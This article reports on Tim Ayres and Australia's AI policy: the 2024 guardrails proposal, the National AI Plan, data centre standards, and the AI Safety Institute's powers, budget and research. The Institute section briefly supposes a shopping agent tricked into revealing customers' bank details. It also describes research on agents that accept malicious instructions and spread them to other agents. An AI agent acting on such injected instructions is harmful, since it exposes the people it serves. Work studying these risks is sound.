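# Tim Ayres on Australia's National AI Plan, AI Safety Institute and AI regulation

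## Tim Ayres and the AI policy he inherited

Tim Ayres is an Australian Labor Party senator for New South Wales who has been Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science since 13 May 2025. These posts made him the minister chiefly responsible for federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI). In late 2025 he announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI systems and advises on their risks, and released the National AI Plan, a policy document that relied on existing laws instead of a single AI law. In November 2026 his government said it would, after all, create a regulator and legislate safety duties for companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

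Ayres inherited a detailed proposal for binding AI rules that his predecessor, Ed Husic, had published eight months earlier. Much of the later dispute over Ayres's policy is about what happened to that proposal.

### Career

Ayres was born in Sydney in 1973, studied industrial relations at the University of Sydney and joined the staff of the Australian Manufacturing Workers' Union (AMWU) in 1996. The Parliament of Australia's biography, *Senator the Hon Tim Ayres*, lists him as an organiser in the union's New South Wales and Australian Capital Territory branch until 2004, then assistant secretary until 2010 and secretary until 2017. Those posts add up to 21 years, four fewer than the "twenty-five years as an AMWU official" he cited in *Ministerial Address to the Lowy Institute*.

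Early in his career, Ayres worked in the Riverina, an inland farming region, among metal tradesmen in country towns and workers in food processing and the apple industry. According to the Australian Labor Party's *Tim Ayres*, he returned to Sydney in 2000 to coordinate bargaining for maintenance and manufacturing workers in aviation and defence. He still draws on those years. In the Lowy speech, Ayres said he approached AI the way he approached other industrial questions, and he had in mind the decline of manufacturing from 14.8% of Australian output in 1990 to 5.9% by 2020.

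Ayres was elected to the Senate in 2019 and re-elected in 2025. On 1 June 2022 he became Assistant Minister for Trade and Assistant Minister for Manufacturing. On 29 July 2024 he gave up the manufacturing post and became Assistant Minister for a Future Made in Australia, the government's industrial policy programme. He held this post and the trade post until his promotion to cabinet.

Ayres was promoted in the ministry that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced after the 2025 election. The Australian Labor Party's *Ministerial arrangements* (2025) gives 13 May as the day Albanese would recommend the new ministry to the Governor-General, and the parliamentary record lists Ayres in both of his current posts from that date. Husic, previously Minister for Industry and Science, lost his place.

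### Who does what

Andrew Charlton, the Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy, is the other politician most closely tied to the policy. He released the National AI Plan jointly with Ayres, who credited him as a partner in shaping the government's approach. Middleton (2026), in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, described Charlton as AI's chief champion inside the government, but one who talks a good deal about safety and fairness. He told her that promoting AI and making it safe and fair depend on each other, because Australians will not take up a technology they do not trust. In an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, he went further, calling AI "in some ways, incredibly dangerous".

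The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote the 2024 proposal for binding rules and houses the AI Safety Institute.

Since July 2026 the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has also had a large part in the policy, through the Office of AI that Albanese's government created there. *Australia to create Office of AI to shape national artificial intelligence rules* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in The Citizen, says the Office's purpose is to coordinate the national response to AI. iTnews' *Australia to establish government AI office* describes that purpose more narrowly as coordinating regulation. The Office also designs the AI Standards, planned legislation that began as rules for large data centres and that the government extended in November to the safety of frontier AI.

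Middleton's reporting suggests that the Prime Minister stepped in because state governments were competing for investment, technology companies were complaining that policy lacked coherence, and Labor was divided. Some in the party wanted light regulation and legal exemptions to attract frontier AI companies, while others wanted AI tightly contained. Albanese set out his position in a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, shortly before the party's national conference.

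For some months, then, Ayres was the minister for AI policy while officials in a department he did not administer were designing the policy's main legislation. In November 2026 he also became a minister administering the Prime Minister's department. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Instruments of appointment of ministers of state* (2025) shows that each minister's commission names a department to administer under section 64 of the Constitution. A minister with such a commission has authority over every part of that department and over the legislation it administers, according to the department's *Ministerial offices, departments of state and guide to responsibilities* (2025). The second commission therefore gave Ayres formal authority over the Office of AI.

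### The guardrails proposal of September 2024

The most developed AI policy Ayres inherited in May 2025 was a proposal for ten "mandatory guardrails", binding duties for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had proposed them in a consultation document, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). The government had concluded from an earlier consultation that voluntary commitments by companies would not prevent harm.

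Australian privacy, consumer and anti-discrimination law already applied to AI. The case for new duties was largely that many existing laws bind the business that uses a system but not its developer, and tend to apply after somebody has been hurt. The department wanted duties that took effect before a system went on sale, as the rules for medicines and medical devices do.

Everything depended on what counted as high-risk. For a system with known or foreseeable uses, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed that organisations consider the risk of harm to:

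- an individual's human rights
- an individual's physical or mental health or safety
- an individual's legal position, including through defamation, or something of similar significance
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the wider economy, society, environment and rule of law

A sixth principle required firms to weigh how severe and how widespread the harm would be. The European Union and Canada had instead drawn up lists of high-risk uses. The department worried that a list would catch harmless products. Principles avoid that problem but give firms less certainty, because each has to judge its own case. In the paper, the department asked respondents whether they would prefer a list.

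General-purpose AI needed separate treatment because nobody can foresee all the uses of a model that can be adapted to almost anything. The department had not quite settled which of these models the guardrails should cover. It first limited the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models, then proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models. Its consultation questions asked whether to do so or to use another test, such as a computing threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 floating-point operations or the advice of a scientific panel.

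Some of the guardrails concern how an organisation runs itself. It would have to publish an accountability process with named responsibilities (guardrail 1), run a risk management process (2), keep records that outsiders could inspect (9) and, before the system went on the market, pass a conformity assessment (10), which checks that it has met the other duties. The department left open whether the developer, an outside assessor or a public authority would carry out that check.

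Other duties concern the system itself. Organisations would have to secure it and document the quality and origin of its data (3), test it before release and monitor it afterwards (4), and make sure a person could understand how it worked and intervene (5). The remaining duties are owed to other people. Organisations would have to tell users when AI was making or informing decisions about them, when they were dealing with a machine and, as far as the technology allowed, when content was AI-generated (6). They would also have to give people harmed by a system a way to contest the outcome (7), and companies along the supply chain would have to share information about data, models and faults (8).

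Developers of general-purpose models would also have to check them for dangerous capabilities through adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour. Any organisation training a large, state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous emergent capabilities would have to disclose the training run to the Australian government. These provisions are the part of the 2024 paper most similar to the frontier AI duties the government promised two years later.

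An automated CV scanner shows how the scheme would have worked. The department classed software that decides whether an applicant is suitable for a job as high-risk, because it can shut people out of work and discriminate against whole groups. Amazon, for example, abandoned a recruiting program that favoured men. A software company selling such a scanner to a supermarket chain would have to trace and check its training data, look for bias, test the product, complete the conformity assessment and tell the chain what the scanner could not do reliably. The chain would have to train the staff who oversee it, tell applicants that AI was involved, handle their complaints and report serious failures back to the developer. If the chain later retrained the scanner on its own hiring records, it might need a fresh assessment. Software that fills in payroll forms from existing attendance data would probably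 be exempt from these requirements.

### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The paper left penalties and enforcement to depend on which kind of law the government chose. It offered three.

| Option | Where the guardrails would sit | Who would enforce them | Reach over AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Domain-specific | In existing laws, amended sector by sector | Existing regulators with their current powers | Only where a current law can already impose duties before sale |
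| 2. Framework law | In one new law, taking effect as other laws are amended to refer to it | Existing regulators, using their current penalties | Limited by the scope of the amended laws |
| 3. Standalone AI act | In one new law for the whole economy | An independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers | Direct |

Under Option 1, businesses and regulators would work with laws they already knew, a firm in a single sector would face little duplication, and the government could learn as it went. But the Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected the option to worsen existing gaps and inconsistencies. Regulators might define AI differently or lack the money or expertise to act, and a company working across several sectors could face several versions of the same duty.

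A framework law would fix the problem of definitions by stating once what high-risk means and what the guardrails require. But those provisions would have no effect until parliament or a regulator wrote them into other rules. The framework would therefore still depend on many agencies amending their laws at about the same time, and it would have the same limits as those laws, including their weak control over developers.

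Only a standalone AI act, a single law for the whole economy, would bind developers directly and have one regulator enforce the duties. The objections were that it could duplicate existing law, that regulators would be difficult to coordinate, and that setting up or expanding an enforcement body would take time and money. To limit duplication, the department suggested following a Canadian bill that left out medical devices and other products already under similar oversight.

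The department did not formally recommend any of the three options, but its analysis leaned towards option 3, an act. It said good drafting could reduce two of that option's three drawbacks, while option 1 might need parts of the other two options to impose pre-sale duties across the economy.

Consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024. The government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility*, a briefing from the law firm MinterEllison (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024).

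### The advisory body that never formed

Husic had also sought outside expertise through two easily confused bodies. One, the AI Expert Group, was temporary. Husic named its twelve members in February 2024 (Husic, *New artificial intelligence expert group*, 2024). They first met on 2 February and helped the department develop the guardrails. Their term ran to 30 June 2024 (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *New expert group will help guide future safe and responsible AI Australia*, 2024).

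Husic announced a permanent AI Advisory Body in 2024 and the 2024–25 budget funded it, but the government never appointed any members. Officials spent 15 months and nearly $200,000 cutting almost 300 applicants to a shortlist of 12, according to Information Age's *Govt spent 200k on AI group before axing it*, which drew on documents released under a Senate order. The government dropped the plan in late 2025, and officials were told to attribute the decision to the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI".

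The opposition saw a political motive. In a press release titled *LABOR SILENCES BUSINESS AND PANDERS TO UNIONS ON AI*, the shadow industry minister argued that companies had lost their main forum for influencing AI regulation while Ayres was inviting unions to the "top table" (Hawke, 2025). That is a partisan reading, and the documents reported by Information Age do not establish it. Startup Daily saw the change as a shift from outside oversight to technical expertise within government, at the AI Safety Institute. Either way, independent specialists lost a regular way to advise the government.

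### The position in mid-2025

When Ayres took over, the advisory body had a budget but no members, and the government had not made a decision on the guardrails seven months after consultation closed. A Senate committee on the adoption of AI had delivered its final report in November 2024 and was still waiting for a response, which the government did not table until 1 April 2026, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government response* (2026). In the meantime, businesses had a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the department had written to match the proposed guardrails so that firms could prepare for them. The government also had separate reviews of health, consumer and copyright law.

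Ayres could take up any of the three legal options, or set the guardrails aside and keep amending individual laws as problems appeared. Amending laws this way resembles option 1, since both rely on existing laws and regulators, but option 1 would also have written the ten duties into those laws. In 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had described case-by-case amendment as what would happen without coordinated action, and had warned that dealing with AI sector by sector was already leaving consumers with uneven protection.

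## The National AI Plan, data centres and workers

Ayres and Charlton released the *National AI Plan* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) on 2 December 2025. Its three goals are to capture the opportunities of AI, share its benefits and keep Australians safe. Six of its nine actions fall under the first two goals and deal with investment, business use, jobs and public services. The other three concern safety.

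### Measures and money

The government planned to capture the opportunities by building digital infrastructure, backing Australian AI companies and researchers, and attracting investment. The infrastructure is largely data centres, the buildings full of servers that train and run AI models. Between 2023 and 2025, companies announced Australian projects that could grow to more than $100 billion (sums are in Australian dollars unless marked otherwise). That total assumes the projects reach their full size. The largest project the department lists is Southgate, on which the company Firmus planned to spend $4.5 billion at first and possibly $73.3 billion in the end.

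The government also promised to survey the country's computing capacity, look for public datasets that could train AI, and run an "AI Accelerator" round of the Cooperative Research Centres, an existing grant programme that pairs businesses with researchers.

To share the benefits of AI, the government first wanted more small firms to use it. The department reported that 40% of organisations in the cities were adopting AI, compared with 29% in the regions. The National AI Centre, a government unit that advises businesses, would take over an existing programme to help small and medium-sized firms. Vocational colleges would teach more AI skills, and every federal agency would have a chief AI officer. Many of these measures were already under way. For example, the government had released its AI plan for the public service three weeks earlier.

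Most of the funding was also old. The department describes the headline sum of more than $460 million as "existing funding" that the government had already made available or committed. Over $362 million of it is research grants. The rest is $47 million for a graduate scholarship programme, $39.9 million for the wider AI industry (including the National AI Centre) and $17 million for the small-business programme. The department gave no figure for the AI Accelerator.

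In his address to the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, on the day of the launch, Ayres instead said the government was investing the $460 million in "AI-related training programs, support and advisory services". On the department's breakdown, about $104 million of it fits that description. In *National AI Plan*, their press release for the launch, Ayres and Charlton named only one sum of government money, $29.9 million for the AI Safety Institute, which belongs to the third goal. The government therefore gave no figure for any new funding for the first two goals.

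The department also pointed to $1 billion for critical technologies under the National Reconstruction Fund, a public investment fund, but AI is only one of the eligible technologies. Kylie Walker, who heads the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering, told the business magazine INTHEBLACK that the plan was "a start, but not a big-ticket tool".

### The argument from manufacturing

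At the Lowy Institute, Ayres defended the plan mainly as industrial policy. He argued that the country had lost more than factories in the long decline of manufacturing. When car making moved offshore, the country also lost management skill, research capacity and the ability to take up new technology. The pandemic exposed these losses, because borders closed and goods stopped arriving.

Ayres did not want the same thing to happen with AI. The United States and China were competing for control of the technology and its supply chains, and he wanted Australia to make some of it as well as buy it. As a new minister in mid-2025, he had told Smith in *Minister Tim Ayres says job fears shouldn't hold Australia back* that he did not want the country left "at the end of someone else's technological supply chain". At Lowy he also rejected shutting AI out, calling it impractical and "an act of intergenerational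 robbery".

Ayres saw Australia's advantages as its land, potential for renewable energy, closeness to growing Asian markets and membership of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. In July 2026, in *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, ABC Afternoon Briefing*, he said the aim was to have companies train frontier models in Australia. He noted that local firms already made more specialised models for farming, mining and manufacturing.

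The comparison with manufacturing is weakest on employment, since a car plant employs thousands of people and a data centre does not. Ayres accepted this on the day of the launch, saying in *Interview with Sally Sara, ABC Radio National* that data centres are "not big employers". He said they would still give Australia "a stake in this system" by paying for new electricity supply and providing computing power to Australian researchers and companies. Hosting the buildings doesn't guarantee these benefits, because a foreign company can run foreign models in an Australian data centre and send the profits home, so his argument depends heavily on the conditions the government attaches.

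### From principles to legal duties

In the plan, the government promised to write national principles for data centres with the states and territories. It published them on 23 March 2026 as the Data Centre Expectations. Under the Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026), companies building or expanding large data centres should:

- serve the national interest, including security and the protection of data
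- add clean power or storage and pay their share of grid costs
- limit their water use, report on it and pay their share of water infrastructure
- create well-paid jobs and train Australian workers
- give local start-ups and researchers computing power on favourable terms, if they sell computing on a large scale

These conditions did not change any law. They offered developers an incentive of faster federal review, because regulators would prioritise the proposals that best matched the conditions and give no priority to energy-intensive projects that fell short. This gave the federal government less leverage over developers that mainly needed state approvals. Unions and industry groups broadly supported the conditions. The Electrical Trades Union called them an important step, according to ECD Online's *ETU responds to govt's data centre expectations*, while IT Brief Australia's *Australian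 data centres welcome AI rules, seek clarity* (2026) reported that operators still saw gaps in the detail.

Ayres then signed memoranda of understanding with two technology companies on Australia's behalf. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the first on 1 April. In the text published by the Australian Government (2026), Anthropic promised to align its Australian operations with the Data Centre Expectations and to study AI's effects on industries such as farming and health care, using its data on how people use AI. It also intended to "take steps towards" giving local industry and researchers access to its infrastructure.

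Jane Livesey, Microsoft's president for Australia and New Zealand, signed the second on 23 April. In that text, Microsoft committed to meeting the Data Centre Expectations and said it would help add renewable power with backup supply (Australian Government, 2026). It also promised to keep supporting AI training for workers, students and small businesses.

Neither memorandum has legal effect, and neither gives the company that signed it preference in procurement, grants or regulation. In *New agreement on AI collaboration with Microsoft*, Ayres and Charlton also welcomed Microsoft's $25 billion investment and its plan to train three million workers, but neither figure is in the memorandum. After the Anthropic signing, a critic interviewed for AAP's *AI giant Anthropic signs safety pact with Australia* urged the government to put real money into AI rather than rely on a non-binding document.

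On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Albanese announced that the conditions would become law. In *AI in Australia's interests*, he said the government would bring legislation for the AI Standards to parliament early in 2027. The main subjects were the same as in March, but the energy duties were stricter.

| Subject | Data Centre Expectations, March 2026 | Planned AI Standards, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
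| New power | Add clean generation or storage to offset demand | Underwrite new supply and put at least as much energy into the grid as the centre takes out |
| Grid costs | Cover a share of transmission and distribution | Pay the full share of connection costs, with none passed to homes or businesses |
| Peak demand | Be more flexible about when power is used | Cut power use when the grid needs it |
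| Water | Use efficient cooling and pay a share of infrastructure costs | Minimise use and pay for any extra infrastructure |
| Force | Priority in federal assessments | Legal obligation |

Ayres denied that this was a change of course, calling it "a steady evolution" in *Interview on ABC AM with Melissa Clarke*. That is a reasonable description for data centres, since the government had kept its aims and spent four months trying to achieve them by agreement.

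In September the government asked for public comment on the details. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Getting it right* (2026) separates requirements for all large data centres from extra conditions for AI training, such as investing in local skills and research. The rules would start at 30 megawatts, with a further threshold at 100, according to Mills's *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW* (2026).

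### How the energy rule would work

Albanese wanted large data centres to be "net-generators, not net-users" of electricity. A company can do this by underwriting a power station that someone else builds, which means promising to buy the power for long enough that banks will lend the developer the money.

Microsoft has already done this with the Walla Walla solar farm in New South Wales. In 2021 it signed a 15-year contract to buy power from the developer, FRV Australia, and the contract helped FRV secure funding, according to Technology Record's *Microsoft progresses plans for clean energy with FRV Australia*. The 300-megawatt farm is now fully operational and feeds the shared grid that Microsoft's data centres draw from.

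A solar farm reaches its full capacity only in strong sun. If, for illustration, Walla Walla averages a quarter of its capacity over the year, it will generate as much energy as a data centre drawing a constant 75 megawatts uses, but the data centre would still need another source of power every night. For this reason Albanese also asked companies to pay for "firming", meaning batteries or other plant that can supply electricity on demand. He did not say whether companies would have to balance their use over a year, a day or an hour, which would considerably affect the cost of complying.

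The example also shows how hard it is to say how much of a project each backer underwrote. RenewEconomy's *NSW solar farm to supply Microsoft data centres now fully operational* reported that Microsoft bought only part of the output and did not disclose how much. The Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a government-owned lender, committed $100 million in loans, according to CEFC's *Powering Microsoft data centres with Walla Walla sunshine*. Microsoft signed its contract five years before the Data Centre Expectations existed. The new law will need a test for which power counts as new, or companies could meet it with projects they had already agreed to support.

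### The states and the call for a moratorium

Queensland and the Northern Territory objected to the renewable part of the rule because they wanted data centres to be able to run on coal and gas. The territory's government called the federal plan an "overreach", according to Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Australia is preparing to impose its data centre energy rules* that, the day before the Prime Minister met state and territory leaders, the federal government was preparing to legislate despite Queensland's refusal, and that doing so raised constitutional questions.

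Albanese compromised on his renewable energy plan for data centres at the meeting on 26 August. National Cabinet (2026), the forum of the Prime Minister and the state and territory leaders, agreed in a joint statement to develop consistent mandatory standards for energy, water and land use. The statement does not mention renewables. According to Shepparton News, Albanese told reporters that the common position was "flexible" because the states differ, while the South Australian premier, Peter Malinauskas, said renewables would still be the main source of power. Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* reported that Queensland and the Northern Territory will not have to make renewables compulsory.

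Clayton Utz lawyers Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026) saw the outcome as a gain for the federal government, writing in *Nine governments, one rulebook* that it turned a federal policy into a commitment shared by nine governments. That is true of the decision to have binding standards, but the states committed to very little on energy. A company in Queensland might be able to meet a duty to add power by paying for a gas plant, which would protect other customers from shortages but not reduce emissions.

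The Greens wanted the government to stop new data centres until the standards became law, and Climate Control News' *2027 too little, too late* (2026) reported a similar demand from Greenpeace. Ayres called the Greens' idea "a pretty dopey position that just takes us backwards". He argued that Australia must not stand still, and in the meantime the government was working through the Data Centre Expectations with the states and signing memoranda with technology companies.

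Those interim measures are not binding, so a data centre approved before the law takes effect could avoid the new duties unless parliament applies them to existing projects. Albanese had argued for acting quickly in his July speech, warning that the country could not reopen negotiations after companies had built "whatever they want, wherever they want". A moratorium would prevent such approvals but could send investment to other countries, which worried Ayres more.

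### Jobs and unions

Drawing on his years as a union official, Ayres told Smith in 2025 that automation in manufacturing had meant "jobs changing, some jobs going" and investment in new ones. He did not claim that AI would spare every job, but he thought that standing back from it would lead to more job losses than adopting it.

He also concluded from those years that new technology works better when workers have a say in it. He said so at an Australian Financial Review summit a few weeks after becoming minister, and by his own account the newspaper ran an opinion piece the next morning headed "Tim Ayres is wrong". When he told the story at the Lowy Institute six months later, he had not changed his mind and said there was "no world where trade unions are not a valued partner".

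The National AI Plan reflects this view. In it, the government said workers and unions must have "a strong voice" in how workplaces adopt AI. It listed surveillance and discrimination among the risks of using software to hire people or allocate shifts. The government wanted employers to consult workers, involve them in designing the systems and tell them what data the software used to judge their performance. It also promised to examine whether workplace law dealt adequately with AI.

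The opposition said the plan had been "written by unions, for unions". O'Brien, Hawke and Kennedy (2025), in *TIM AYRES' EARLY CHRISTMAS PRESENT FOR THE UNIONS*, argued that letting unions help design workplace AI would destroy productivity. But the plan gave unions no new legal right to be consulted or to block anything. The same release was more convincing when it criticised the government for trying to attract data centres without an energy plan for them. At that stage, the government had only promised to write principles.

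Unions wanted more than consultation. New South Wales was moving towards a law that would let them scrutinise and veto companies' use of AI. Sara asked Ayres twice whether he supported such powers, and he said only that the state would adopt its own framework and that cooperation worked best. The Australian Council of Trade Unions, the national union federation, was pressing for workers to have a bigger say, and in July 2026 Karvelas asked whether the AI Standards would give them one. Ayres replied that the standards would apply to large data centres, and that Australia already had an "absolutely robust" system of workplace law. Amanda Rishworth, the employment minister, was discussing possible changes with unions and employers.

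Laura Jayes of Sky News objected in *Interview on Sky AM Agenda with Laura Jayes* that many businesses have no unionised workers. Ayres answered that employers who had never dealt with unions were now ringing them for advice. Even if so, employers would still decide whether to involve unions, which is what the unions wanted to change. On 20 July the government listed AI safety at work among its reform priorities, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), so some change to the law remained possible.

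### Copyright

Writers, musicians and journalists objected to companies training AI on their work. The government ruled out a text and data mining exemption, which would have let developers copy published material for training without permission, but did not settle how creators would be paid. Ayres repeatedly said the government would not weaken copyright law. Albanese said artists must control the price of their work and that "anything less, is theft". Jayes described a stalemate in which copyright owners wanted to negotiate their own deals, while Anthropic, a possible investor in Australian data centres, did not want individual deals because of the precedent they would set abroad. Ayres said government leadership could break the deadlock and left the work to the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland. Ayres would not give a date when asked whether there would be an agreement by the end of 2026.

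## The Australian AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute was the main new measure under the plan's third goal, keeping Australians safe. Ayres and Charlton announced it on 25 November 2025, a week before they released the plan.

### The Seoul commitment

Britain, the United States and Japan already had AI safety institutes. Australia had promised to set up its own at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Charlton said at Ayres's press conference, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (2025), that the government was now delivering on that promise.

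Campaigners had spent much of the 18 months in between asking what had happened to it. Australians for AI Safety, a coalition of experts and advocacy groups, pointed out in a Medianet release that the countries at Seoul had agreed to "create or expand" such institutes and that Husic had not said how Australia would do so. David Pocock, an independent senator, was concerned that Husic kept appointing temporary expert groups without moving towards a permanent institute. In March 2025 hundreds of AI experts, public figures and other Australians called for an institute and guardrails for high-risk AI. The government agreed to the institute but left mandatory guardrails out of its plan.

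Australia, Germany and Italy all signed in Seoul and had no national institute. Germany and Italy belong to the European Union, whose AI Office does similar work. Some reports called Australia the only signatory without an institute, which is true only if that office counts as one.

Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors, who speaks for the coalition, welcomed the announcement, saying a world-leading institute would help Australia understand advanced AI and prevent serious risks from it. Another campaigner called the announcement excellent news but was still waiting for details of the government's wider approach. The UTS Human Technology Institute (2025), a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, also welcomed it. Its co-director Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, expected the new institute to play "a key role in protecting Australians from AI systems that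 cause harm". Sadler was concerned mainly with the most capable future models, while Santow's description also covers ordinary software that already makes decisions about people. The government had not yet published a budget for the AI Safety Institute, which would have to do both jobs.

### An adviser without powers

Many early readers understandably took the Institute for an enforcement body. The government's press release, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025), promised it the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". Information Age's *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* repeated the point, and the law firm Gadens, in *Australia launches AI Safety Institute and releases National AI Plan*, described it as "a national watchdog". Unions welcomed a body that could hold developers to account, according to techpartner.news'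 *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*.

In his opening statement at the press conference that day, Ayres said the Institute would test and monitor models, work with researchers, and advise the government on gaps in the law or in its own expertise. He did not mention compliance. On 2 December he said the Institute would advise while existing regulators acted. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources was blunter in a February 2026 briefing to Charlton, which the government later released under freedom of information law. The briefing, *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), says the Institute "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and has no statutory powers.

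The briefing divides the work among four teams:

- Emerging AI Risks tracks new developments in AI and the harm that existing systems cause.
- Technical AI Safety Evaluation tests advanced models and researches how they fail.
- AI Risk Advisory advises agencies and regulators on good practice, and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies.
- AI Regulatory Engagement handles requests from the rest of government, follows changes in the law and tracks what regulators do about the risks.

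Suppose the testers found that outsiders could trick a shopping agent into revealing customers' bank details. The Institute would tell the privacy and consumer regulators, suggest ways to reduce the risk and track their response. If existing law did not bind the developer, the Institute could advise the government to amend it. The National AI Centre would turn the finding into guidance for businesses, since the Institute does not offer a public advisory service. The Institute itself could not fine the developer, demand its records or take the product off the market.

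Charlton defended this design at the launch by arguing that any rules written then would be out of date within six to twelve months, while an expert team can keep learning. That is a good reason to have the team, but it doesn't settle who acts on its findings. Many existing laws do not bind developers, so a test could reveal a dangerous model that no regulator has clear authority to restrict.

In his July 2026 speech, *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton said Australia does not let aircraft fly without certificates of airworthiness and should not let unaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) into critical infrastructure. An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft, but the Institute could only advise others to act. In November 2026 the government said it would create a regulator to work alongside the Institute.

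### The budget

The department received $29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, followed by $7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The four-year sum also appears in a table the department gave to senators, Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. Press reports usually give it as $29.9 million. Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, compared that figure with the funding of the British and Canadian institutes:

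| Institute | Reported funding | Average per year | Multiple of Australia's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | $29.9 million over four years | about $7.5 million | 1 |
| Canada | $50 million over five years | $10 million | 1.3 |
| Britain | $120 million a year | $120 million | 16 |

Australia's first-year funding was $3.5 million, which the British institute would spend in about 11 days. That comparison is a little unfair, because the Australian financial year was nearly half over when Ayres announced the Institute. The remaining $26.4 million averages $8.8 million a year over the next three years. Britain also has about two and a half times as many people as Australia, which explains part of the gap, but it still spends between six and seven times as much per person. Australia and Canada spend roughly the same per person.

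Total funding matters more than funding per person, however, because a model is just as hard to test in a small country as in a large one. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales's AI Institute, told Australia's ABC News (2026) that the "big challenge" would be to give meaningful advice with this level of funding. He thought the AI Safety Institute would have to choose its subjects carefully.

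Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, argued in April for giving the institute $100 million a year, more than 13 times the annual average in the government's plan (*Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, Chaney 2026). She said this would be a tiny part of a $735 billion federal budget and could make Australia a world leader in AI safety. The May budget seems to have added nothing, since the funding figure at a Senate hearing on 2 June was still $29.9 million.

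### Pocock's questions

Pocock asked Ayres at that hearing why the Institute had so much less money than its British and Canadian counterparts. The hearing was one of the regular "estimates" sessions in which senators question ministers and officials about spending. Pocock also asked why the government had not publicly announced the appointment of the Institute's head, Kate Conroy, a few weeks earlier. Dudley-Nicholson reported that Pocock told Ayres the government was "really out of step with most Australians" on AI and its effects on democracy, society and jobs.

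Ayres replied that the Institute had received "substantial investment" and was only one part of a three-part plan. He said officials were still recruiting and had deliberately set the Institute up like the British and Canadian institutes, which also sit inside government departments. He said he had "no apprehensions" about getting frank advice from his own department.

Ayres's comparison with Britain and Canada was a fair answer to anyone who thought the Institute should be independent, but it did not address Pocock's point about money. He also said the Institute would "get stronger and better over time", but in the published budget its annual funding falls from an average of $8.8 million to $7.9 million in 2029–30. The Institute could still improve by hiring well and learning from its partners.

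One of those partners, the national science agency CSIRO, works with the Institute on technical research. CSIRO's acting chief executive told the same hearing that the agency was going ahead with cuts of 300 to 350 research roles, according to the Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2026). Ayres pointed to an extra $387.4 million for CSIRO over four years, but the agency's leaders said it still had to make the cuts to make its finances sustainable.

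### Staff and early work

Ayres had promised an institute "up and running early in 2026". Whether he met that date depends on what counts as running. Officials told him in November 2025 that parts of its monitoring and international work already existed, but that hiring and buying computer systems would take several months. They expected the Institute to be able to test frontier AI in-house by 30 April. In May a departmental spokesperson would say only that it would be "operational soon". In July Ayres told Jayes of Sky News that it had been working for five months, while Charlton said July was within its "first month of operations". The most likely explanation is that Ayres was counting from the early monitoring work and Charlton from the start of full operations.

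Recruitment had begun over the summer. Good Ancestors advertised the jobs in *Join the founding team* and told people worried about AI risk that early recruits could have an unusually large effect. Applications for most research, engineering and leadership jobs closed on 18 January.

Conroy started as general manager in May. She is a philosopher and air force reservist who continues to lead the Royal Australian Air Force's work on responsible AI, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute* (2026). Her doctorate, from Rutgers University, covered epistemology, cognitive science and applied ethics (ASPI's *Dr S. Kate Conroy*). She helped the air force introduce its first AI system to run live on an aircraft, on the Poseidon P-8A patrol plane, and called the system "a helper, not a decider". She had also written risk rules for the Queensland government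 and co-authored a framework for public-sector AI that became a national standard in 2024. ABC News noted that the government had chosen an ethics specialist over a conventional technical expert or a former regulator.

Other recruits have brought the technical experience. Charlton said in July that the team included people who had worked at Google DeepMind and at Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute. Paul Salmon, an expert in safety science, was joining that month to lead research in that field. Charlton did not give the total number of staff.

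Ayres said that the Institute was already testing frontier models with technical partners, but he did not name the models or give results. Britain's institute has been more open. It was among the first organisations to publish an evaluation of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release as too dangerous. The Australian tests may still be useful to officials in private. Ayres had promised that the Institute would operate with "transparency", but outsiders cannot check the quality of its work without published results.

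Charlton described two research projects in more detail. The first, with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, is about what happens when many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision) interact. If one business's agent accepts a malicious instruction or makes a mistake, it may pass the problem on to other businesses' agents. Charlton compared this to a traffic jam, which can form even when every driver obeys the rules. The two institutes are developing a framework to help researchers and policymakers understand such risks.

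CSIRO leads the second project, with help from the Institute and British partners. The project is about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and in particular how humans can check the work of very capable systems on a large scale. Charlton expected results later in 2026.

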